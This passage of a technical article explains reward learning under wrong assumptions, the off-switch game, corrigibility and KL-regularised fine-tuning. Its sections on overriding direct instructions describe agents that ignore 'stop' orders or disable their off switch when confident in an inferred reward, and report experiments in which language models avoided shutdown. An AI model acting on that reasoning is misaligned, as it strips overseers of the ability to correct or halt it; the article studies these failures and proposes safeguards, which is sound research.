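| B2 | Adds imaginary ones | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong set often made no difference to what the robot did. The averages for A1 and A2 are mirror images because swapping the real and assumed sets turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is exactly zero if each pair of sets is as likely as its swapped version and the person would make the same choice from either set.

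B3 is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's assumed set. In one example, both routes open to the person were bad, and they chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set included that route, but every other route in that set was shorter and had less lava. The robot therefore concluded that the person wanted a long trip through as much lava as possible, which is the opposite of the truth. The average for this class is uncertain because it comes from 24 runs, and the worst of them, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of it.

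The sets in that experiment were random, but an ordinary human habit can cause similar problems. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, because people tend to treat a goal as the place to stop. The robot assumed that the person had also considered one route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and this mistake led to a regret of 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes the B3 error less likely. This is reasonable but not safe. The robot in the peanut example went wrong because it assumed more options than the shopper had considered.

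Pairwise comparisons avoid much of this problem because the designers know which two answers they showed, though not whether people read both. Suppose 70% of users who read both answers prefer the shorter one, but 30% of all users pick the long answer, which is displayed first, without looking at the other. The long answer then gets 51% of the votes, and a system that assumes everyone read both will infer that users slightly prefer longer answers.

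People can also read an answer and misjudge it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an evaluator who misses a security flaw in a piece of code and rates it as if it were secure. In the paper, the system can still infer how much the evaluator values secure code if it has the right model of what the evaluator believed about each piece. Without that model, the reward can remain ambiguous.

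### A wrong model of how choices follow from reward

Even if the features and options are right, the system still needs a rule that connects rewards to behaviour. Let $f$ be the rule that the designers assume, $g$ the rule that people really follow, and $R^*$ the person's true reward. With unlimited data, the system learns some reward $R_H$ that satisfies

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

If $f$ and $g$ differ, $R_H$ may differ from $R^*$, and what matters is by how much. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which differences between $f$ and $g$ are harmless for the standard rules. These rules include the Boltzmann model, the likelihood that Ramachandran and Amir used, in which better actions are exponentially more probable.

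If the learned reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one, the Boltzmann model works even when people depart from it, as long as every action remains possible and the best actions remain the most probable. But a fine-tuned assistant seldom reaches the optimal policy, so it also matters how the reward ranks imperfect ones. For the whole ranking to be right, the designers can be wrong only about $\kappa$. A person who chooses more carefully in some situations than in others already breaks this condition. If the designers instead assume that people always act optimally, there is no room for error, even when only the optimal policies need to match.

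A wrong $\kappa$ is harmless here because it multiplies every reward by the same number and so leaves their ranking unchanged. This guarantee assumes unlimited data and a system that optimizes only reward. With few votes, $\kappa$ affects how quickly the evidence outweighs the prior, and in RLHF it changes the size of the rewards relative to the KL penalty.

Errors in discounting future rewards are more dangerous. The Boltzmann model needs a discount rate $\gamma$, which sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. Designers often pick it somewhat arbitrarily. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023.

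The proof uses the rewards that cancel out, described in the previous section. Suppose a person can go straight to a destination or make a detour through one extra stop, and the designers assume $\gamma = 0.99$. Take any reward function, add 990 for arriving at the stop and subtract 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At the assumed discount rate, the later loss is worth 990, so the change cancels out and no behaviour could reveal it. If the person's real discount rate is 0.98, the loss is worth only 980 and the detour gains 10. The original and changed reward functions can then have different optimal routes, and the system has only its prior to choose between the two functions.

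A smaller error in the discount rate doesn't remove the problem, because larger amounts can make up for it. If the real rate is 0.9899, adding 99,000 and subtracting 100,000 again leaves a gain of 10. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible if there is any error in the discount rate, however small. The same holds for errors about how actions change the world.

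Small errors about behaviour can also be serious. When a person chooses almost at random, a tiny change in their choices can reverse the preference that the system infers. Such a reversal can matter, because near-random choices may come from someone who cares a lot but makes many mistakes, as well as from someone with little at stake. Skalse and Abate show that these reversals are possible under any rule in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann model. Excluding very small reward functions doesn't help, because a reward function can be large and still consist almost entirely of amounts that cancel out.

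These are worst-case results, so a single strange reward function is enough to break a guarantee. In the detour example, a prior that makes rewards near 1,000 very improbable would remove most of the danger. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the allowed rewards could help, but only if the true reward stays in the set, which is another structural assumption. Their longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of people caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them. Improving a model of human choice is therefore probably worthwhile even though no realistic model will be exact. The results about discounting apply to robots and to AI agents that work through many steps, but not to an assistant that people judge one answer at a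 time.

### What a richer hypothesis space costs

Allowing a model to represent more possible rewards can correct a structural assumption. Adding sources as a feature fixes the length-only model completely, given enough votes. Reward models built on language models allow still more possibilities, since they take the whole text of an answer as input and can in principle respond to any feature of it. But a larger hypothesis space contains more rewards that fit the same feedback, so the result depends more on the prior.

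Estimating the reward for length takes more data when the reward for sources is also unknown. Suppose only the longer answer has sources in 98% of pairs, and only the shorter one does in the other 2%. Estimating the reward for length to a given precision then takes about 13 times as many votes as it would if the reward for sources were already known. Nearly all the useful information comes from the 2% of pairs in which the shorter answer has the sources.

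Designers can reduce this penalty by asking better questions. If sources chose the longer answer in half the pairs and the shorter one in the rest, the 13-fold penalty would disappear. Two papers on robots automate this idea. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that people's demonstrations provide little information about and asks for extra demonstrations that address them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also detects such features, then uses targeted preference questions to resolve them. Both methods start from a list of candidate features that designers supply, whether written by hand, learned or drawn from a language model. Good questions can settle the weights of features on that list but can't directly give weight to a missing one.

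Making the model of human choice more flexible is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann show that there are limits to what a system can learn about people's biases and rewards together from behaviour alone. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

Allowing more hypotheses can even make inference worse if some other assumption is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* with ordinary regression, which predicts a number from input variables. Their model assumed that every data point was equally noisy, but about half the points had no noise and sat exactly at zero, while the rest had twice the assumed variance. The prior allowed prediction rules with up to 50 variables, including the correct rule, which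 used four.

As data came in, the posterior moved towards rules with more and more variables instead of the expected four-variable rule, and its predictions were poor. It eventually recovered, but this took much more data when the limit was 100 variables instead of 50. When the assumption about noise was correct, the extra hypotheses did no harm.

The failure occurs because Bayesian prediction averages over hypotheses. Complicated rules agree with one another at zero and disagree elsewhere, so their averaged prediction is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere. This imitates the uneven noise that no single hypothesis could express. The average therefore assigns high probability to the data, and the posterior gives the complicated rules more weight, even though they predict the actual values badly. Berk's theorem describes the posterior's limit as data accumulate, and this example shows that approaching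 that limit can take a lot of data. Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up "evilly chosen" and leave open how often the problem occurs in real data.

Their repair is to give the data less weight. They raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_\eta(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; P(D \mid \theta)^{\eta}\, P(\theta)$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and at $\eta = 0$ the posterior stays equal to the prior. Their method, SafeBayes, tries a range of values for $\eta$ and predicts each data point from the ones before it. It scores each value by the average loss from drawing a single hypothesis from the posterior, rather than the loss of the averaged prediction, so hypotheses that predict badly on their own can't score well by being averaged together. In a version of the experiment with 100 data points, it chose an $\eta$ of about 0.4. SafeBayes did far better than standard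 Bayes when the noise assumption was wrong, and only slightly worse when it was right. Choosing $\eta$ by the usual Bayesian method didn't work, because it picked values close to 1.

For human feedback, this repair has the drawback of giving the prior more weight. At $\eta = 0.4$, overturning the assistant's 99-to-1 prior in favour of short answers would take 14 more votes for long answers than against them, instead of six. The repair also doesn't correct for a missing feature, because the exponent scales the evidence for every hypothesis equally and so leaves the closest allowed hypothesis the same. After 10,000 votes, the length-only model would still put the reward for length at about 0.85, with the confidence it would have had after 4,000 votes without the repair.

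## When an inferred reward overrules a direct instruction

A reward-learning system can interpret the order "stop" correctly and still carry on. The methods described so far treat an instruction as evidence about what the person wants, not as a command the system must obey. They combine that evidence with the prior and any earlier feedback. The system then takes the action with the highest expected reward, which may not be the one the person asked for.

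### How much one "stop" counts

Suppose an AI agent is about to install an update on a company's server. The update is worth +10 if it is good and −100 if it is bad, and stopping is worth zero. The designers assume that a supervisor says "stop" with probability 0.05 if the update is good and 0.95 if it is bad. "Stop" is therefore 19 times as probable when the update is bad, so hearing it multiplies the agent's odds that the update is bad by 19.

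| Prior probability of "bad" | After one "stop" | Expected value of continuing | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.019 | +7.9 | Continues |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | −65 | Stops |

In the top row, the prior overrides the order, since an agent with the other prior would have stopped when given the same order. A bad update does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, so the agent stops only if the odds that the update is bad exceed 1 to 10 after the order. This corresponds to odds of 1 to 190 before the order, so the agent's choice changes at a prior of 1 in 191, or about 0.5%.

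If only 0.1% of updates are bad, as the agent believes, then 98% of stop orders would be mistakes and continuing is the better choice. But if 10% are bad, an agent with that belief loses about 65 on average each time it ignores an order.

The supervisor's error rate is an assumption too. If the designers had set it at 0.1% instead of 5%, one order would raise the probability from its prior of 0.001 to 0.5, and the agent would stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that a request to shut down is itself a credible sign that continuing could be catastrophic, so an agent that cares about human preferences should often become willing to shut down once someone asks, especially if people can convey how worried they are. An urgent or well-explained order would count for more in the calculation, because people seldom give one by mistake, but whether it is enough to make the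 agent stop still depends on the prior.

Clearer orders seem to help with language models. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, then warned them that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The models had two conflicting instructions, and it may have been unclear which took priority, so the experiment doesn't show that they were weighing orders as evidence about a reward.

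### When it pays to defer

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot would choose to let a person switch it off. The robot wants to maximise the person's utility but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action worth $U$ to the person, and it has three options. It can act immediately and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that they allow it. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

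$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

A perfectly rational person blocks the action only when it would harm them, so the robot can't lose by waiting for their decision. If the robot gives any probability to both good and bad outcomes, waiting is strictly better, even if it is 99.9% sure that the action is good.

With a person who makes mistakes, the result depends on how certain the robot is. A robot that is completely certain of $U$ has no reason to wait for anyone who might choose wrongly. If the robot's belief about $U$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, then

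$$\Delta = \tau^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that the person reverses the robot's best guess. Uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, as long as the person's choices follow the value of the action. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

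*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error. For the server update with a prior of 0.1, waiting is worth 8.05 and acting immediately is worth −1, so the agent waits. With a prior of 0.001, waiting is worth 9.49 and acting immediately is worth 9.89, so the agent acts without waiting to hear from the supervisor.

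The two choices are connected. For an agent that would otherwise act, the gain from bypassing the person is

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] = \Pr(\text{stop}) \times \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{stop}]$$

The right-hand side is positive exactly when the agent would ignore a "stop" order, so a prior strong enough to override the order also gives the agent a reason to disable the switch.

Designers could make an overconfident robot easier to correct by making it less certain, but a robot with too little confidence is not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most valuable to the person when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

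The result for rational people also holds only if the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Otherwise the robot might disable the switch, learn more elsewhere, and then decide. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI agent might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

A rational person may also know too little. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. Code for the new system crashes the old one, but code for the old system does little harm on the new one. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks first, and 1.75 if it runs old-system code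 without asking and asks only about new-system code. The assistant is right about what the user wants and still does better by not always deferring.

### Robots that learn from orders

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that reduces its uncertainty by learning from orders. In each round of the simulations, a person orders one of ten actions and the robot decides whether to obey. The reward is a weighted sum of ten features of the action, and only the person knows the weights. The person usually orders a good action but makes mistakes, with $\kappa = 0.5$. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action that scores best by that estimate.

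With a correct model, a robot that acts on its posterior mean estimate of the person's reward weights never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It does better unless the person always gives the best order. The robot can learn the weights from many imperfect orders well enough to recognise a bad one. As it learns, it obeys less often, and eventually it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

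This advantage can disappear if the robot's model is wrong. When Milli and colleagues left out features the person cared about, the robot became less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, the robot became more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than one that always obeyed.

Part of the reason is that the robot can follow an order only if some set of weights makes the ordered action best. Suppose a car can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, and its only feature is speed. A positive weight on speed makes fast driving best and a negative weight makes slow driving best, so the car will never follow an order to drive at medium speed. Adding features makes more actions best under some set of weights, so the robot can follow more orders. Extra features also slow its learning, as the previous section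 showed, but here that mostly makes the robot more obedient.

The simulated robot used the weights that best fit the orders, with no prior. Milli and colleagues prove that if any robot of this general type would follow the person's first order, the robot without a prior would too. A robot with a prior may refuse that order even when some set of weights would explain it. A wrong value of $\kappa$ also doesn't affect the robot without a prior, even after only a few orders.

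The paper also proposes a test for missing features. The robot always obeys the first ten orders, and checks whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them in the long run when none were.

### An error that no order can correct

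Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a programming mistake can leave a robot with no reason to obey. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's scenario, a robot chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The value of the risky action depends on a number $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the person knows $\theta$. There is a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the reward function.

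| Choice | Value if $\theta = 0$ | Value if $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true reward ($2 - 52\theta$) | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, faulty reward ($2 + 52\theta$) | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Shutting down after starting the risky action | 0 | 0 |

A robot with the faulty reward starts the risky action whatever it believes about $\theta$. When the person sees this and orders it to shut down, the robot continues, because it expects a reward of either 2 or 54 from continuing and 0 from shutting down. The order doesn't change its belief about $\theta$ either. Shutting down is never the best choice under the faulty reward, so the robot attributes the order to human error, which is equally likely for both values of $\theta$.

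Two independent stop orders would have overcome the prior of 0.001 in the server update, but no number of orders would be enough here, because the robot gives the true reward function a probability of zero. The worst case occurs in only 5% of runs, but its −50 makes the average outcome negative whatever the person does.

If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can do much better by ordering the safe action and then ordering a shutdown if the robot ignores that. A working robot gets 1 and a faulty one gets 0, which averages 0.9. But if a faulty robot can reach the same outcome by a route where nobody can shut it down, it will take that route, and the average becomes negative again. Offering a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because working robots would then shut down too.

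Carey also found a gap in the test for missing features. Suppose a robot's software records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot predicts the person's orders perfectly and passes the test, then repeatedly takes the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

Carey chose the payoffs and the 10% error rate to illustrate the problem, so the scenario doesn't show how common such errors are. But people need a shutdown order most when something else has gone wrong, so obedience to it shouldn't depend on a correct reward function.

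### Placing deference outside the learned reward

Carey suggests a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system, provided that the system has no incentive to remove it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a change that developers could apply to any goal. This change would not rely on the off-switch game's assumption that the system is already trying to maximise human utility, a condition that is itself hard to achieve.

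Adding an obedience bonus to the reward doesn't reliably make an agent obey. Suppose obeying a stop order earns 50 and each task the agent completes by ignoring it earns 20. The agent obeys if two tasks are left but not if there are three. An infinite bonus would make every obedient plan equally good, so the agent couldn't choose between them. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose ranking the objectives instead. The agent compares plans by obedience first and considers task performance only to break ties.

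They also argue that designers should build this ranking in because it is hard to learn from preference data. If people usually want the system to keep running, and the data don't record whether they had told it to stop, the system will learn that people prefer it to stay on and will try to prevent shutdown.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) divides the reward into five separately scored parts. In order of priority, they cover deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The task score has a fixed maximum, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to defer. So in a one-step version of the off-switch game, the best policy is always to wait for approval, however often the person makes mistakes.

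The guarantee is weaker when the heads are learned. Nayebi proves a bound on the probability of failure that depends on the largest error in any situation, not the average error. One unusual situation in which the system badly misjudges deference could therefore make the bound useless. The multi-step version also requires the smallest safety margin to exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the total weight, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate. Because that margin is less than a quarter of the total weight, $\gamma$ must be below 1/9, whereas an agent doing a long task would normally need a rate close to 1.

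Fixed deference also gives up the advantage that Milli and colleagues found for a robot with a correct model. In the server example, if only 0.1% of updates are bad, always waiting for the supervisor loses 0.40 per update. But if 10% are bad, bypassing the supervisor loses 9.05. So if the designers think there is more than about a 4% chance that the true rate is 10%, always waiting is better. Milli and colleagues similarly want robots to err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable, but eventually to judge which orders to follow.

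Other built-in designs can reduce performance much more. Thorstad criticises agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between short and long runs, so that they would have no reason to resist shutdown. These agents choose at random between a short run and a long one, even if the long run would achieve far more.

An obedient system can still do harm if the person approves a harmful action. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) treats obedience as a constraint on the system instead of a part of its reward, and adds two more constraints. The person must ask for a shutdown whenever one is needed, and shutting down must be safe, which it might not be for a system running an electricity network. Checking either of these exactly would require knowing the person's true utility function, which the system was trying to learn.

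## The reference policy in KL-regularised fine-tuning

Like Carey and Everitt's constraints, the KL penalty in RLHF is separate from the learned reward, but it keeps the assistant close to the reference policy's behaviour instead of making it follow anyone's orders. The reference policy therefore acts as a prior, and the trained assistant is a compromise between what people preferred and what the reference policy already tended to write. If the optimiser works perfectly, a short formula describes this compromise exactly.

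### The optimum and its Bayesian reading

RLHF looks for the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. To find it, write the reward as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ and combine the two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

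The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, as Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in a short proof. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. For any two responses, $Z(x)$ cancels:

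$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule for odds. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and training as a way to approximate the posterior. They use this to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy always writes the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect, whereas a posterior keeps some of the prior's variety.

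The analogy does not hold for the amount of evidence. Suppose 70% of people prefer response B to response A. Under Bayes' rule, with the two hypotheses from the five-vote example, each net vote for B adds 0.85 nats to the log-odds that people prefer B. After 1,000 votes the total is about 340 nats, enough to outweigh almost any prior. In RLHF, the votes train the reward model instead. A thousand votes give an estimated reward difference of about 0.85, and a million make that estimate more precise but not larger.

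The designers then divide that difference by β, which they chose and which doesn't shrink as labels accumulate. The feedback therefore counts as 1/β net votes under Bayes' rule. At β = 0.1, that is ten net votes, or 8.5 nats, whether a thousand people voted or a million. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their reading offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

The prior also measures how likely the reference policy is to generate a response, not how likely people are to prefer it. The policy may give response A a probability of 90% only because A's wording was common in its training text.

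### How much agreement it takes

Let $c$ be the reference gap, the log of how many times more probable the reference policy makes the rejected response than the preferred one. The optimum makes the preferred response the more probable of the two only if the difference in reward, divided by β, exceeds $c$. If the reward model is perfect and κ = 1, the difference in reward equals the log-odds of the human preference. So if a share $p$ of people prefer the response, the condition is

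$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} > \beta c$$

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, state the same condition in terms of rewards. They point out that RLHF is still working correctly when a pair fails the condition, because its objective is a trade-off and the result is the best one available. The table gives the agreement needed to meet the condition.

| Reference gap | Rejected response is more probable by | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
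|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 nats | 9 times | 90% | 55% | 51% |
| 5 nats | 150 times | 99.3% | 62% | 51% |
| 20 nats | 500 million times | over 99.99% | 88% | 55% |
| 50 nats | 5 × 10²¹ times | over 99.99% | 99.3% | 62% |

People seldom agree at the rates in the lower rows. In *JudgmentBench*, they picked the better output 66.9% of the time. At β = 0.1, that rate is enough to overcome a gap of only 7 nats.

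Gaps of 20 or 50 nats are ordinary for long responses. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this product shrinks roughly exponentially with length. One of their models, based on Llama-2-7B, had a perplexity of about 5, so a typical token had a probability of about one in five. Each extra token then lowers the response's log-probability by about 1.6 nats, so 13 extra tokens, about one short sentence, are enough to create a gap of 20 nats.

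Two responses of equal length can still have very different total log-probabilities. If the log-probability of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, the gap between two 200-token responses has a standard deviation of 30 nats.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, measured how often the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. They used UltraFeedback, a public set of about 61,000 comparisons, and three reference models based on Llama-3-8B. Stronger reference models did this less often, but even one that had already gone through preference optimisation did it in about 45% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Not all of these pairs would end in an override, since that also depends on β and the size of the gap.

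Gaps between individual responses also exaggerate how hard it is to change an assistant's general behaviour. Suppose the reference policy writes a long answer one time in ten. A particular long answer may be 50 nats less probable than a particular short one, but there are so many more possible long answers that their probabilities add up to 10%. If all long answers have one reward and all short answers another, the relevant gap is between the two groups, and it is only log 9, or 2.2 nats. At β = 0.1, 55% agreement is enough to make long answers more common than short ones. The 50-nat gap matters when people want one particular response, such as a specific fact or wording that the reference policy almost never produces.

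### Majorities and minorities

Past the threshold, the preferred response becomes more probable than its rival, and β also determines by how much. Xiao and colleagues argue that an assistant should reproduce the proportions of people's preferences, so if 70% prefer B, it should write B 70% of the time. In their example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat one needs to know whether its customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

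The KL-regularised optimum rarely gets these proportions right. The table shows the probability it gives to A, out of the two responses, when 70% of people prefer B. That probability should be 30% by Xiao and colleagues' standard.

| β | Reference gives A 90% | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 30% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.28 | 30% | 5% | 0.5% |
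| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.002% |

In the first column, the reference policy overrides the majority at β = 1, since an even reference would have produced B 70% of the time. At β = 0.1 the model follows the majority, but the 30% of people who prefer A almost never get it. A β of 0.28 matches the 70/30 split in preferences, but on a prompt where the reference policy leans the other way, the same setting produces A only 0.5% of the time. No β would match the split on that prompt, because the reference policy gives A only 10% and any reward in favour of B pushes it lower.

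The table already assumes a perfect reward model, so better preference data wouldn't remove this bias. Xiao and colleagues show that the other penalties in KL's family, the $f$-divergences, don't remove it either. With any of them, the optimum multiplies the reference probability by some function of the reward, so the reference policy's bias remains. Only KL gives the right proportions when the reference is even and β = 1.

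In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the assistant virtually ignores a minority's preference. A low β can cause this, and so can a lopsided reference policy. If the reference gives one of two responses nearly all the probability, the tuned model tends to do the same. To see how common lopsided reference policies are, they generated pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one response in the pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in response length are part of the cause.

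Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which rewards variety. Setting the reference policy to a constant and β to 1 in the earlier derivation gives an optimum proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. Two responses then appear in the same proportions as people's preferences for them. But the bonus also rewards any improbable text, including gibberish. In practice, Xiao and colleagues therefore keep the KL penalty for text to which the reference model assigns too low a probability, and use the bonus for the rest. The reference model still determines which text counts as plausible, but it no longer affects how the plausible responses are ranked.

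They tested this by measuring the divergence between the tuned model's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's preferences. Preference matching reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B (at β = 1) and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B (at β = 0.1). A divergence of 1.57 is still large, since a model would get that score if it always gave a response that it should give 21% of the time.

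The OPT-1.3B figure is also hard to interpret because Xiao and colleagues divide the learned rewards by β before using them as the target. At β = 0.1, this turns a 70% preference into 99.98%. The model got closer to this greatly sharpened version of the reward model's preferences, which isn't the same as reproducing the split among people.

On Llama-2-7B, preference matching also increased the average response length from 108 to 254 tokens and raised perplexity from 4.8 to 5.6. The extra length may arise because there are many more possible long responses than short ones, so a policy that weights every plausible response by its reward alone will tend to write long ones. If so, removing the reference policy's bias introduced an unintended bias towards length.

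Matching the proportions of labellers' preferences isn't always desirable. If people are split between coffee and tea, it seems reasonable for an assistant to suggest each some of the time. But if 30% of labellers prefer the wrong figure for the maximum dose of a medicine, an assistant that matches them will give that figure 30% of the time.

### When rewards are equal

Lowering β increases the effect of differences in reward, but it doesn't change the relative probability of two responses with the same reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that the second term in the log-ratio formula is zero for such responses, so the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum equals the reference policy's ratio at every β. The same is true of forward KL, which reverses the two policies in the KL penalty.

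Equal rewards are common when models train on tasks with checkable answers, where every correct answer scores 1 and every other answer scores 0. Here, Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers. The probability of a wrong answer falls to zero, while correct answers keep the same probabilities relative to each other. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't remove the prior's influence over which correct answer the model gives.

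Human comparisons can also give two responses, A and B, equal rewards, either because nobody cares which one they get or because half of people prefer A and half prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a reward difference of zero in both cases, so if the reference policy produces A nine times in ten and B otherwise, the optimal policy does too. This is harmless when nobody cares, but when people are evenly split, the assistant produces B only a tenth of the time even though half of them want it.

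When rewards do differ, a very low β can exaggerate trivial differences. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that if two responses are equally probable under the reference policy, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, makes one of them about 10⁴³ times more probable than the other. Between these extremes is a single value of β at which the reference policy's leaning and the reward exactly cancel:

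$$\beta = \frac{r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

This threshold is 0.39 in the first column of the last table. The reference policy's most probable option wins above it, and the majority's preferred option wins below it. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed the formula in a small simulation, where it predicted a switch at 0.132 and the optimum moved from one option to the other between 0.15 and 0.10.

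The β needed for a given result depends on the prompt and the model, so a β copied from another project may not give the prior the same strength. Dymetman calculates β for right-or-wrong rewards. For the optimal policy to be right 90% of the time, β must be 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

In their first experiment with a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either a 1 or a 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula predicts that the base model's ratio will persist, so it explains the preference for 1 but not why the runs collapsed to one answer or why some settled on 2. Something in the training process must have pushed the model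 away from the optimum the formula describes.

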